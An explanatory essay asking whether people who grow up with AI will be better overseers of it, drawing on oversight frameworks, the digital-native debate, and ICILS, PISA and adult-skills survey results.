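# Will future human overseers be more capable of supervising AI?

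## What does supervising an AI system ask of a person?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Software companies practise it when their engineers review AI-written code. The European Union's AI Act will require it from December 2027 for systems it classes as high-risk. Many plans for safe AI depend on people doing this job well, and some also assume that people who grow up with AI will do it better than people can today.

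The columnist Stephen Bush encountered that assumption among regulators at a closed-door conversation about AI between experts and policymakers, which he described in *There's no such thing as a digital native* (The Irish Times, 2023). One attendee said that the challenge was "too big" for the current cohort of regulators, but that the rising generation of digital natives would resolve it. Marc Prensky introduced the term "digital native" in 2001 for someone raised among digital technology and therefore supposed to be fluent in it. Bush, who used to count as one himself, called the attendee's view "alarming wishful thinking". He argued that the technology people grow up with keeps changing. He had a computer for as long as he can remember, while people five years younger had smartphones from their early teens, and the gap between the two is already large. He also saw little evidence that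 digital natives had regulated online industries any better than their elders had. One man's experience doesn't settle the question, but it is a fair challenge to the attendee, and answering it requires a clear idea of what the job involves.

### Overseers, auditors and users

An overseer is a person whose job is to monitor an AI system and who can correct, override or stop it. For example, a software engineer is an overseer if she reads the code an AI agent has produced and fixes or rejects it before it goes into a product. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of review as an example of oversight, which it defines as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. An engineer who approves code she cannot follow meets neither part of this definition.

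An auditor is a person outside the operating team who examines whether an AI system meets stated requirements. New York City requires a simple version of this work for automated hiring tools. Under a final rule that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in 2023, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects in each category of sex and of race or ethnicity, then divides each share by that of the most-selected category. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75.

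Auditing the developer of a leading general-purpose model is a much bigger job. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to be able to examine model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff, so they can verify companies' safety and security claims. They also warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks because the systems keep changing.

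A user is anyone who relies on an AI system's output and decides whether to accept it, such as someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together and acts on the answer. Users are the least prepared of the people who check AI. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 research seminar, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, does not count patients who use mental health chatbots as oversight personnel, and the AI Act puts no duty of oversight on private end-users. No employer trains these people or gives them time to check. But Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University told the seminar that users' informal experiments often expose harms that formal audits miss.

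One person can hold more than one of these roles. A radiologist who reads a scan with a diagnostic tool is a user of it, and she acts as an overseer when she overrides its finding and reports a pattern of mistakes. Most of the literature uses "oversight" to cover governance, review after the event, and real-time intervention. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve the word for the first two and call real-time intervention "control".

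### What effective oversight requires

The most careful account of when oversight works comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and ask what must be true of a person who can reliably reduce one. Their answer has four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives no causal power.
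- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and gives due weight to the interests of those whom the system affects.

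An effective overseer needs all four. How much of each is enough depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave that open.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turn these conditions into questions an organisation can ask about a particular job. They treat monitoring as detecting signals, which depends on whether the overseer has the right information, notices the part that matters, and interprets it correctly. Intervening then depends on whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether any action is feasible at that moment, given the time available and the resources it would take.

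Their worked example is a hiring system. Applicants record video answers to interview questions, software transcribes them, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each applicant from 0 to 100 percent fit. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which can lower the score. The errors are worse when the applicant's first language is not English. A hiring manager oversees individual cases and decides whom to invite to an in-person interview.

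Suppose a good candidate with a cheap microphone gets a low score. To catch the mistake, the manager needs to know what a good answer sounds like. She also needs to know how this system fails, or she will take the low score as a sign of a weak applicant. She needs the original recording and a tool that warns her when the transcript is unreliable. She needs time to watch the recording, and Gaube and colleagues expect her to have little of it when there are many applications. She also needs the authority to ignore the score and the willingness to use it, although she answers to a group leader for finishing the task quickly. Even then, she sees one applicant at a time, and a drift in scores against a group of applicants shows up only in aggregate data. This is why the example adds a technician and a compliance officer.

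Oversight has failed in practice for lack of each of the last three. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into categories of support. Advisors had formal authority to change the result, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and the understanding to override the system, but management set volume targets and many employees passed the notices on without proper review.

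A new generation of overseers would still depend on employers and system designers for time, authority and access to evidence. A more gifted advisor in the same Polish job centre would have had the same caseload and the same manager. If being born later helps at all, it should help with knowledge of the task and of how the system fails. But knowledge of how a system fails goes out of date. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) tells organisations to re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. Growing up with the AI of 2026 would, at best, teach someone how that AI fails, and later systems may fail differently.

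### Operating a system and judging its output

Supervising an AI system takes two kinds of skill that are easy to confuse. Operational skill is the ability to carry out routine actions on a device or program, such as opening a link or downloading a file. Evaluative skill is the ability to judge whether information or output is correct, reliable or biased. The hiring manager uses operational skill to open the dashboard and play the recording, and evaluative skill to decide whether the score reflects the candidate or the quality of the microphone.

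Sterz and colleagues assume that an overseer can already handle the operational part of the job, which means knowing what a stop button is and using a computer as well as an ordinary consumer. Almost everything hard about the job is evaluative. Manheim and Homewood similarly call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and note that people often take the necessary understanding for granted. So evidence that young people are quick with devices, even if it were solid, would do little to show whether they can supervise AI.

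Skill at evaluating an AI system's work is also specific to a subject. Sterz and colleagues point out that a physician with long experience of a disease is better placed to notice when a system misdiagnoses it. That experience would not help her much in reviewing code.

Two problems can weaken evaluative skill or keep people from using it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without checking it, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system raises no alert. It is more likely when the system usually works well, because people then sensibly turn their attention to other things. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Gaube and colleagues see this as a central dilemma, because using AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it.

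Research on scalable oversight tries to make the job more manageable by developing methods that let weaker supervisors, human or AI, reliably judge the work of stronger AI systems. For example, one AI might check another, or two might debate in front of a judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such a protocol in production. When AI systems do the supervising, someone still has to establish that they are trustworthy, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as a core gap in the research.

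### More skilled, or skilled enough?

"Will future overseers be more capable?" can be a question about absolute capability, asking whether people in, say, twenty years will have more of the relevant skill than people have now. It can also be about relative capability, asking whether they will have enough skill to supervise the AI systems of their own time. People could become more skilled and still not be skilled enough to supervise those systems.

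Take a reviewer who checks AI-written code for errors. The figures are invented.

| | Today | In twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code the AI writes per day | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors per 1,000 lines | 10 | 5 |
| Errors per day | 10 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer catches per day | 6 | 12 |
| Errors that get through per day | 4 | 38 |

The future reviewer is twice as good as today's, and the AI makes half as many errors per line. But the AI writes ten times as much, so the share of errors the reviewer catches falls from 60% to 24%. A study that gave both reviewers the same test would correctly report that the future reviewer did better, but it would not count the 38 errors that reviewer misses in the AI's larger output. The attendee at Bush's meeting said that the next generation would resolve the problem. That depends on the relative claim that reviewers will keep up with the AI, while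 most of what people say about digital natives bears only on the absolute claim that they will be better reviewers than today's.

Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets, and they say it could widen or narrow as AI takes over more of AI research. A greater volume of work widens it, as in the table. It also widens as the capability gap grows, meaning the difference in relevant skill between an AI system and its supervisor. Errors may become harder to notice, or results may rest on mathematics that the reviewer has never seen. Researchers who no longer do the hands-on work may also lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase that lets them spot faults.

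Other changes would narrow it. AI systems, unlike human colleagues, leave logs of their work, automated checking tools may improve, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes. Chan and colleagues draw an analogy to programming languages. Developers once wrote software in assembly, instruction by instruction. Higher-level languages now let them build far more complex programs that still behave roughly as they intend.

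If something like that happens with AI, people might not need to become more skilled. If the future AI in the table instead made half an error per 1,000 lines, it would produce five errors a day. A reviewer no better than today's, who can find six, could in principle catch them all, as long as they were no harder to see than the old ones.

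## Where did the idea of the digital native come from?

The idea began as an argument about schools. In *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants*, Prensky (2001), an education writer who also ran a company that made learning games, blamed the troubles of American education on a mismatch between students who had grown up with computers and teachers who had not. The internet activist John Perry Barlow had already used the metaphor in 1996, when he described children as "natives in a world where you will always be immigrants". Prensky later claimed credit for popularising the distinction and, until someone found an earlier use, for adding the word "digital".

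### Prensky's argument

Prensky started from the hours that young people spend with technology. He estimated that the average American graduate had spent over 10,000 hours on video games and 20,000 watching television, but less than 5,000 reading. In the notes to *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants, Part II* (2001), he called these figures order-of-magnitude approximations. He had worked out the reading figure from the online book list of one unusually keen reader.

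He inferred from this immersion that students now "think and process information fundamentally differently from their predecessors". His evidence was research on how experience changes the brain. Musicians, for example, have a cerebellum about 5% larger than other people's. Such changes take hours of focused attention, and Prensky pointed out that children give video games that kind of attention. He acknowledged that nobody had yet examined digital natives' brains, but called the indirect evidence "extremely strong". This was too confident, because the research on musicians suggests that long practice can physically change the brain, but it can't show that a whole generation has changed, or that practice at games helps with anything else.

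Prensky then described young people as "native speakers" of the digital language and adults as immigrants who can learn it but always keep an accent. His examples of the accent included printing out emails and phoning someone to ask whether an email had arrived. He concluded that teachers should go faster, teach less step by step and use games. His own company had made a game in which engineers learned design software by using it to save a space station.

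Some of the abilities he credited to gamers would be useful to an overseer, such as watching several places at once and working out the rules of a system by trial and error. But he also thought that digital natives had probably lost some capacity for reflection, which is how people draw general lessons from experience, and he wanted teachers to find ways to restore reflection and critical thinking. So even in 2001, the inventor of the term did not say that digital natives would be better at judging a computer's output.

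Prensky later moved further in that direction. In *H. Sapiens Digital* (2009), he wrote that the distinction between natives and immigrants would matter less once everyone had grown up with digital technology. He proposed "digital wisdom" instead, meaning both the wisdom people gain by using technology and good sense about how to use it. It had little to do with when a person was born, and his examples included Barack Obama and Rupert Murdoch. He added that knowing how to use a technology makes a person no wiser than knowing how to read does, and that digital wisdom has to be taught. This comes close to the distinction between operational and evaluative skill. Fourteen years later, the attendee at Bush's meeting was still relying on the 2001 version.

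### What the critics found

Bennett, Maton and Kervin (2008), in *The 'digital natives' debate*, looked for evidence for two assumptions behind the idea: that young people have sophisticated technical skills, and that growing up with technology has given them their own way of learning.

On skills, they cited a survey of 4,374 students at 13 American institutions. Nearly all of them used email and word processors, but only about 21% made content for the web. In an Australian survey of university students, 21% kept a blog and 24% used social networks. On learning, they pointed out that earlier generations did their homework in front of the television, that multitasking can damage concentration, and that students change their approach from one task to another. They suggested there might be as much variation within the generation as between generations.

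In the studies most relevant to oversight, researchers watched students search the web. Middle-school students made "hasty, random choices" among the results. Bennett and colleagues argued that being able to find cheats for a computer game doesn't mean a teenager can judge whether a website is useful for a school project. Because these studies looked only at students, they can show that many young people lack a skill, but not whether older people have more of it.

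Bennett and colleagues also compared the debate to a "moral panic", the sociologists' term for public alarm that goes beyond the evidence. Writers announced a crisis and dismissed teachers who doubted it as lazy or out of touch. Prensky's revised idea, "digital wisdom", did not persuade the critics, and Bennett and Maton (2011) argued that researchers should abandon it along with the idea of the digital native.

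In *Digital natives*, Helsper and Eynon (2009) compared age groups using a 2007 survey of 2,350 people in Britain aged 14 and over, of whom 1,578 used the internet. They defined a digital native by behaviour, as someone who has many devices at home, is confident online, multitasks, goes to the internet first for information and uses it to learn. They compared three explanations for this behaviour: age, years online, and breadth of use, measured by how many of twelve types of online activity a person took part in. Among internet users, age had almost no correlation with years online (r = 0.02), so the researchers could separate the two effects.

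Younger users did behave more like digital natives, which Helsper and Eynon said partly supported Prensky. But breadth of use was generally the best predictor of this behaviour. It had a correlation of 0.49 with how highly people rated their own internet skills, compared with −0.20 for age, with younger people rating themselves higher. Education and gender also mattered for some of the behaviours. Internet use dropped most after the age of 55, although Prensky would have classed everyone over about 27 as an immigrant.

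The result has two weaknesses. Helsper and Eynon analysed only internet users, which leaves out the many older people who never went online and probably makes the generations look more alike than they were. The three learning activities they tried to predict were also among the twelve they counted to measure breadth of use, so breadth of use overlaps with the outcomes it was meant to explain.

Helsper and Eynon also measured skill by asking people to rate themselves, and one of their findings suggests that such ratings can be misleading. Among people who had been online for less than six months, 51% rated their skills as good or excellent, compared with only 28% of those who had been online for six months to a year. Helsper and Eynon called this a "honeymoon" period, before new users discover how much they cannot do. A survey that asks people how well they handle AI could easily pick up the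 same effect.

Income and education explain some of the differences in how people use technology that age does not. Selwyn (2009), in *The digital native*, reviewed the research on young people and described their use of technology as "varied and often unspectacular". Much of it consisted of playing games, sending text messages and looking at things other people had made. Selwyn cited studies from Europe and North America in which computer and internet use was lower among rural young people, girls, and those whose parents had less education. De Bruyckere (2019), in *Myth-busting*, reported Eszter Hargittai's finding that people with higher incomes and more education tend to be better at using technology and online information. If AI follows the same pattern, the generation that grows up with it will differ widely in skill, and its average skill will be a poor guide to the abilities of those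 who become overseers.

De Bruyckere had reviewed the evidence with Paul Kirschner in 2017. They concluded that information-savvy digital natives do not exist and that age has no relationship with internet know-how. The British survey seems to contradict the second conclusion only if confidence counts as know-how, and confidence is a poor measure of skill. Many parents and teachers have needed a child's help with a device, which De Bruyckere explained by separating "operating the buttons" from the skills needed to find and use information. He wrote that very young children can figure out a device remarkably quickly and may even beat graduate students. But students from middle school to college in 12 American states struggled when researchers tested their ability to evaluate online claims and sources.

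Eynon's *The myth of the digital native* (2020) describes a similar split in a European survey of more than 25,000 children aged 9 to 16 in 19 countries. Their operational skills were consistently quite high, but their skills at navigating information were much more uneven.

### Why the idea survives

Much of Eynon's chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is about why the idea has survived the criticism. Worldwide Google searches for "digital native" had not fallen much since about 2005. She thought technology companies gained most from the idea's persistence. Parents who believe in digital natives buy devices for homework, and governments that believe in them look to technology to reform schools. Selwyn had similarly argued that people use the term less to describe young people than to gain influence over the digital future. None of this is evidence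 that the idea is false.

Eynon's more practical worry was that parents and teachers who think children are experts may decide they have nothing to teach them. Children with nobody else to ask lose the most.

The term can fairly be defended. Eynon accepted that a higher proportion of young people use the internet and other new technologies, and that age is often a strong predictor of use. "Digital native" could reasonably describe someone who started using a technology early and uses it a lot, without implying that they are good at judging what it produces. By 2024, Prensky himself was defending it modestly, saying that framings are "never necessarily true" but that this one had helped adults see why young people did things differently.

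That modest version doesn't support the hope that the next generation will regulate AI better, and neither do the dates. Prensky's natives were born from about 1980 onwards, so the oldest were in their early forties when Bush wrote his column and are about 46 now. Many regulators must already be digital natives. If growing up with computers were enough to make someone good at regulating them, regulation should have started to improve by now.

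### From digital natives to AI natives

Prensky made a similar prediction about AI in a 2023 LinkedIn post called "Our coming AI Natives", which the education writer Stephen Downes discussed on his website. Prensky predicted that the young would "grow up understanding how to control Generative AI", and compared this to the way a child learns to control its own body and thoughts. This prediction is more directly relevant to oversight than anything he wrote in 2001.

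In a January 2024 conversation, published as *Interview with Marc Prensky on Digital Natives and AI Natives* (Demir, 2024), Prensky recalled that around 2000 his young employees looked things up online when he would have picked up the phone, because they had grown up with the tools. He said that children born now will use AI every day in the same way, whether or not adults like it.

He also thought that AI lets people get results just by asking. His example was a girl of two or three who wanted to see a "dog alligator", so her father asked an image generator for one and it appeared. He believed that AI is becoming part of the people who use it, as language and writing did, and that schools can therefore put less into children's heads and asking the right questions becomes more important.

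These are good reasons to expect heavy use, but much weaker reasons to expect the kind of control an overseer needs. Prensky's young employees may have gone online first, but that doesn't tell us how well they judged what they found there. The girl could see at a glance whether she had got her dog alligator, but a doctor needs to know a good deal of medicine to check an AI system's diagnosis. If people remember less because AI can supply the information, they may be less able to check what it tells them, which is a question for research on how AI use affects learning. Prensky also had no cases to go by, since, as he observed in the interview, the only people born in the age of generative AI were about a year old.

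The educator Dave Cormier mocked the idea on Twitter, suggesting that children born in the age of AI were "going to grow gills or something". Downes agreed that the talk of digital natives had been "overblown", but wrote that people do adapt to the technology around them. He thought this had more to do with exposure than with age, and that it was worth asking how people would adapt to AI. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Generative AI in the classroom* warns that exposure alone does not teach people to use a tool successfully and ethically, and that teachers who believe it does will leave those skills untaught.

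Exposure may also matter less as systems become easier to use. Bush noted in The Irish Times that AI had enabled people who know nothing about code to do coding tasks that were once complex. When anyone can operate a system by making requests in plain English, people who grew up with it have less of a head start in operating it.

According to OODA Loop's *The Rise of the AI Natives*, AI natives will enter the workforce in 2039 or 2040 and become eligible for the US House of Representatives in 2045. They would be supervising the AI of the 2040s after growing up with the AI of the 2020s and 2030s. Prensky's own scheme suggests this could be a problem. In 2024 he told an audience that he took to include many digital natives that everyone born before generative AI would be an immigrant to it, and he expected "quantum natives" to come next. If each new technology turns the natives of the last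 one into immigrants, AI natives may well be immigrants by the time they are senior enough to be in charge.

### Four claims to test

Someone who says that growing up with AI will make people better at supervising it could have any of four claims in mind. Each needs its own evidence:

- More use: they use AI more often, for more purposes and from a younger age. Surveys can settle this, and for earlier technologies they have mostly borne it out.
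- More operational skill: they are better at getting a system to do what they want. A researcher could ask people of different ages to have an AI agent sort a folder of invoices, and record who manages it.
- More evaluative skill: they are better at telling whether the result is right. Here the researcher would plant errors in the sorted invoices, then count how many each person found and how many correct entries they wrongly flagged.
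- More knowledge of how systems work: they can predict where a system will go wrong. The researcher could show people a batch of invoices beforehand and ask which ones the agent will misread.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Whatever the test, the advantage would also have to be a cohort effect, meaning it comes from when people were born rather than from their age or the year of the test. If a 20-year-old learns a new program faster than a 60-year-old, the reason may only be that people learn such things faster at 20. The 60-year-old may have learned just as fast forty years ago.

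## Are people who grew up with computers better at using them?

Younger adults do better than older ones on most tests of digital skill, which seems to support the idea of the digital native, but results from school tests are evidence against it. Researchers have given 14-year-olds the same kind of computer test every few years since 2013. Scores have fallen in most of the countries with ten years of results, even though pupils have had more and more technology around them. The school tests also include both operational and evaluative tasks, so they are the more useful guide to how growing up with AI might affect oversight.

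### Ten years of computer tests in schools

The International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS) tests pupils in their eighth year of school, most of whom are 13 or 14. It measures computer and information literacy (CIL), the ability to find, judge, manage and produce information with a computer. Pupils carry out tasks on a computer, such as downloading a file from a chat message or looking for signs that a website is unreliable, whereas people in Helsper and Eynon's British survey rated their own skills. The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA) ran the study in 2013, 2018 and 2023, and the 2023 round collected results from over 130,000 pupils in 35 education systems.

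The IEA divides the scores into four levels. Pupils who reach Level 2 can gather and manage information when the task is basic and explicit, and can make a simple document with a standard layout. Pupils below Level 2 can carry out routine actions and follow explicit instructions, but do not show that they can evaluate information for themselves. Level 2 is therefore a low bar. The European Union wants fewer than 15% of eighth-graders to be below it by 2030. In 2023, slightly more than half of all pupils in the study were below it.

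*Digital Natives—Reality or Myth?*, a February 2026 brief by the IEA's Julian Fraillon, compared these scores with pupils' use of computers. On average, in the seven countries with comparable results for 2013 and 2023, the share of pupils at Level 2 or above fell by 11 percentage points, while the share who used computers at school every day rose by 39 points. The fall was statistically significant in six of the seven. In the larger group of countries with results for 2018 and 2023, the share at Level 2 or above fell by 5 points, and daily use rose by 19.

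The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, runs the study in the United States, which joined in 2018. The average American score fell from 519 that year to 482 in 2023, according to NCES's *U.S. Eighth-Graders' Scores Decline on International Assessment* (2024). A quarter of American pupils did not even reach Level 1. Peggy Carr, then the NCES commissioner, said people might have expected pupils born around the launch of the iPhone to find the test easy.

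These trends come from only seven countries, six of them in Europe (the other is South Korea). The question about use also changed, from how often pupils used "computers" at school in 2013 to how often they used "ICT", the broader term for information and communications technology, from 2018. Some of the 39-point rise may come from the new wording, so Fraillon did not report whether the rise was statistically significant. But use rose by 19 points between 2018 and 2023, when pupils in both years were asked about ICT, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Italy complicates the comparison between those two years because its pupils took the test near the start of the school year in 2018 and near the end in 2023.

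No country that took part in both 2013 and 2023 improved, which is evidence against the expectation that more exposure to computers will by itself produce more skill. But the figures don't show that using computers at school made pupils worse, because many other things changed in those ten years and daily use at school leaves out what pupils do at home.

### Opening a link and judging a website

A pupil's overall CIL score mixes operational and evaluative skill. The individual tasks from 2023 make it possible to look at them separately:

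| What the pupil had to do | Average share who succeeded |
|---|---|
| Open at least one of two links in a document | 94% |
| Download a file from a chat message | 87% |
| Open both links | 73% |
| Give one sign that a crowd-sourced website is, or is not, credible | 32% |
| Describe one way to check whether a website is reliable | 24% |
| Find evidence that two articles differ in how biased they are | 19% |
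| Give one sign that a website advertising a product may not be credible | 16% |
| Describe two ways to check whether a website is reliable | 4% |

Nearly every pupil could open a link, but three-quarters could not describe any way to check the website it led to. If the same pattern holds for AI, young people will easily get answers from AI systems, but most will not know how to check them.

The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the evaluative tasks required pupils to put a reason into words, while opening a link did not. Some pupils may have sensed that a website was dubious without being able to say why. But an overseer usually needs the reason. A hiring manager who feels uneasy about an applicant's score, for example, still has to decide whether to replay the recording, read the transcript or look at other applicants' scores.

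Results also varied widely between countries. The share of pupils who could describe one way to check a website ranged from 7% to 52%, and the share who could judge the crowd-sourced website ranged from 6% to 72%. These pupils were all born at about the same time and took the test in the same cycle, so their date of birth cannot explain these differences. The technology of the day clearly does not determine how well 14-year-olds can evaluate websites. Even in the best country, only 10% could describe two ways to check one.

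Most education systems say they teach students to judge the reliability of sources. This was an explicit part of the curriculum in 30 of 34 countries and an implicit part in the other four.

### Pupils think they are better at this than they are

The IEA also asked pupils how well they could judge whether to trust information on the internet. On average, 84% said at least moderately well. This figure is only roughly comparable with the 24% who could describe one way to check a website, because each pupil decides what "moderately well" means. Still, that rating seems hard to justify for a pupil who cannot name even one method of checking.

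Fraillon sorted 30 countries into three groups of ten by how confident their pupils were. The more confident groups generally did a little better on the evaluative tasks, but in all three groups confidence was still far above performance. The comparison is between countries, so it does not show that a confident pupil is more skilled than a less confident classmate.

Misplaced confidence can be worse for oversight than ignorance. A user who knows she cannot judge a chatbot's medical advice may ask a pharmacist, but one who wrongly thinks she can has no reason to. Overconfidence can also mislead an employer who chooses overseers by asking applicants how good they are with AI.

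Newer results suggest that many pupils approve of checking in principle. In the OECD's 2025 tests of 15-year-olds, 83% agreed that people should check information against other reliable sources before accepting it (Schleicher, 2026, *PISA 2025*). This measures what pupils believe they ought to do, and agreeing takes much less skill than checking. When the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* combined this question with another, only 46% both favoured checking sources and trusted scientific evidence over common sense.

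### What PISA 2025 adds

These answers come from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The 2025 results, which the OECD published in September 2026, cover more than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies. Most of the pupils were born in about 2009, like those who took ICILS in 2023. PISA's harder reading questions require pupils to evaluate claims and combine evidence from several sources, which is much of what an overseer does.

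Between 2015 and 2025, average scores across OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading, 22 in mathematics and 7 in science. According to Schleicher, 20 points is roughly what a pupil gains in a year, so 15-year-olds in 2025 read about as well as pupils more than a year younger did in 2015. The conversion is only approximate, because the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimated a yearly gain in reading of about 11 points in Serbia and 24 in England. From 2018 to 2025, reading scores fell significantly in 56 of the 74 education systems with comparable data and improved in a handful.

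Between 2018 and 2022, pupils' performance fell most on questions that required them to evaluate and reflect on what they had read, or to integrate several pieces of information, and least on questions that only required them to find one piece of information. This resembles the ICILS gap between operating a computer and judging what is on the screen. But over the whole period from 2018 to 2025, the OECD found that the losses were more even across question types, and that text length was still a strong influence. So evaluative reading has clearly become weaker, but it's less clear that it has weakened more than other kinds of reading.

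Hasty answers, meaning those that were both fast and wrong, also nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9% of responses in the reading test. Pupils left fewer questions unreached at the end, so some of the increase may come from pupils who rushed a difficult question where earlier pupils would have run out of time. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share of hasty readers also rose, from almost 7% to 11%, on the very simple statements at the start of the test that measure reading fluency. Such haste would be a serious fault in an overseer, since AI systems can produce text that reads well but is wrong.

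More encouragingly, the science scores of the best 10% of pupils have stayed stable since PISA began measuring the subject in 2006, while those of the weakest 10% have fallen to their lowest level so far. About 7% of pupils reach the top two levels in science, where they can critique methods and evidence in unfamiliar situations. Professional overseers are more likely to come from this group than from the middle of the distribution, so a falling average need not mean a shortage of capable specialists. However, the share of pupils at the top two levels in both reading and mathematics fell by about two percentage points between 2015 and 2025.

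PISA 2025 also included a new test of computational problem solving. Pupils wrote programs from ready-made blocks, built computer models and ran experiments on them, with help from tutorials and feedback. Almost two-thirds reached Level 3 or above, which means they can combine commands into a working program and carry out a basic controlled experiment, such as changing one input to a model to see what happens. The OECD treats Level 3 as a useful benchmark but not a formal minimum.

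This is better evidence that pupils know how systems work than anything in ICILS's list of routine actions. Someone who can learn about a model by experimenting on it has a skill that would help them find where an AI system fails. But the OECD found that only half of pupils both reached this level and had basic proficiency in reading, mathematics and science. An overseer needs both, since checking an answer also takes knowledge of its subject. The test was new in 2025, so nobody can tell whether pupils have become better at it.

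### Younger adults usually do better than older adults

The best evidence for the idea of the digital native comes from adults. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) tests people aged 16 to 65. In its first cycle, from 2012 to 2018, most countries included a test called "problem solving in technology-rich environments", in which people solved problems using a computer. The OECD's *Adults, Computers and Problem Solving* reports that performance was strongly associated with both age and general cognitive proficiency, and that younger adults tended to do better.

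The OECD's *The socio-demographic distribution of key information-processing skills* reports that 41% of adults aged 25 to 65 who had not finished upper secondary school received no score on the test, in many cases because they lacked basic skills such as using a mouse. Among those with a university-level education, only 4% received no score. Older adults have less education on average, so the test probably excluded more of them, and the scores probably understate the gap in operational skill between young and old.

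The OECD replaced the test in its second cycle, partly because of these exclusions. The 2023 survey measured "adaptive problem solving", which means reaching a goal when the situation keeps changing and no method is immediately available. People have to monitor their own progress, which is closer to oversight than routine computer use is. Young adults did best again. The OECD's *Adult problem solving skills* reports that people aged 16 to 24 had the highest average in 16 of 31 countries and economies, and people aged 25 to 34 had it in another 14. The gap between adults aged 25 to 34 and those aged 55 to 65 ranged from 14 points in Sweden to more than 50 in Estonia. Estonia's gap is very large, because it exceeds the test's standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread, which was 47 points.

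Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, also finds that younger adults usually have stronger digital skills. It estimates these skills from the online activities people report, such as checking information or changing privacy settings. The results therefore partly measure use, and they do not show how well people did these things.

Younger adults do have an advantage, which is evidence against dismissing the digital native as a pure myth. Growing up with computers may explain it, but some of the results fit that explanation poorly. Younger adults also did better in literacy and numeracy, where growing up with computers should matter much less. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* also found that, on average across countries, people aged 25 to 34 did better than those aged 16 to 24, although the younger group had grown up with more technology.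 The youngest adults may not have finished their education.

Education is a strong rival explanation. In the first cycle, the OECD attributed older adults' lower literacy and numeracy partly to ageing and partly to younger people often having spent longer in education. Age gaps tended to be larger in countries that had expanded education recently, such as South Korea and Singapore, and smaller in those that had expanded it long ago, such as Germany and the United States. In later results, people aged 25 to 34 scored 15 points higher in literacy than those aged 45 to 54, but differences by level of education were larger, according to the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*.

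### Why one survey cannot settle the question

A difference between young and old people may come from when they were born (a cohort effect) or from how old they are when they take the test (an age effect). Comparisons over time can also pick up a period effect, which comes from the year of the test and changes everyone's score together. For example, the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 Insights and Interpretations* (2024) reports that the share of adults in OECD countries who use the internet rose from 76% in 2012 to 93% in 2023. Adults of many ages therefore gained practice at the same time.

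Suppose that researchers test digital skill in 2025, and 25-year-olds average 70 points, 45-year-olds 60 and 65-year-olds 50. These figures are invented. The table gives three explanations that fit them equally well, and what each predicts for 2045:

| People who take the test | Age only: people lose 10 points every 20 years | Cohort only: people born 20 years later score 10 points more, for life | Age and period: people lose 10 points every 20 years, but everyone gains 10 between 2025 and 2045 |
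|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 in 2025 (born 2000) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Aged 45 in 2025 (born 1980) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Aged 65 in 2025 (born 1960) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Aged 25 in 2045 (born 2020) | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Aged 45 in 2045 (born 2000) | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Aged 65 in 2045 (born 1980) | 50 | 60 | 60 |

A researcher cannot tell which explanation is right from the 2025 results alone. This matters for oversight because many of the people who will be in charge in 2045 are about 25 now. If only age matters, today's 25-year-olds will have dropped from 70 points to 60 by then, the same score as today's 45-year-olds. Their present lead would not be evidence that future overseers will be better.

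A second survey in 2045 could rule out the explanation based on age alone, but it could not separate the cohort explanation from the one that combines age and period, because both predict the same score for every group. A person's birth year is the year of the test minus the person's age, so any steady trend in one of the three can be rewritten as trends in the other two. To choose between these two explanations, a researcher needs evidence from outside the scores, such as whether adults of all ages had received new training or easier software.

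Following people born in the same years from one survey to the next holds the cohort constant. Human Resources Online reported on such a comparison across cycles of the adult survey, writing that in most countries literacy declines significantly after the age of 35, while younger adults generally keep their skills. The decline could be due to ageing or to something that changed between the surveys. Either way, a generation may not keep any lead it has at 25.

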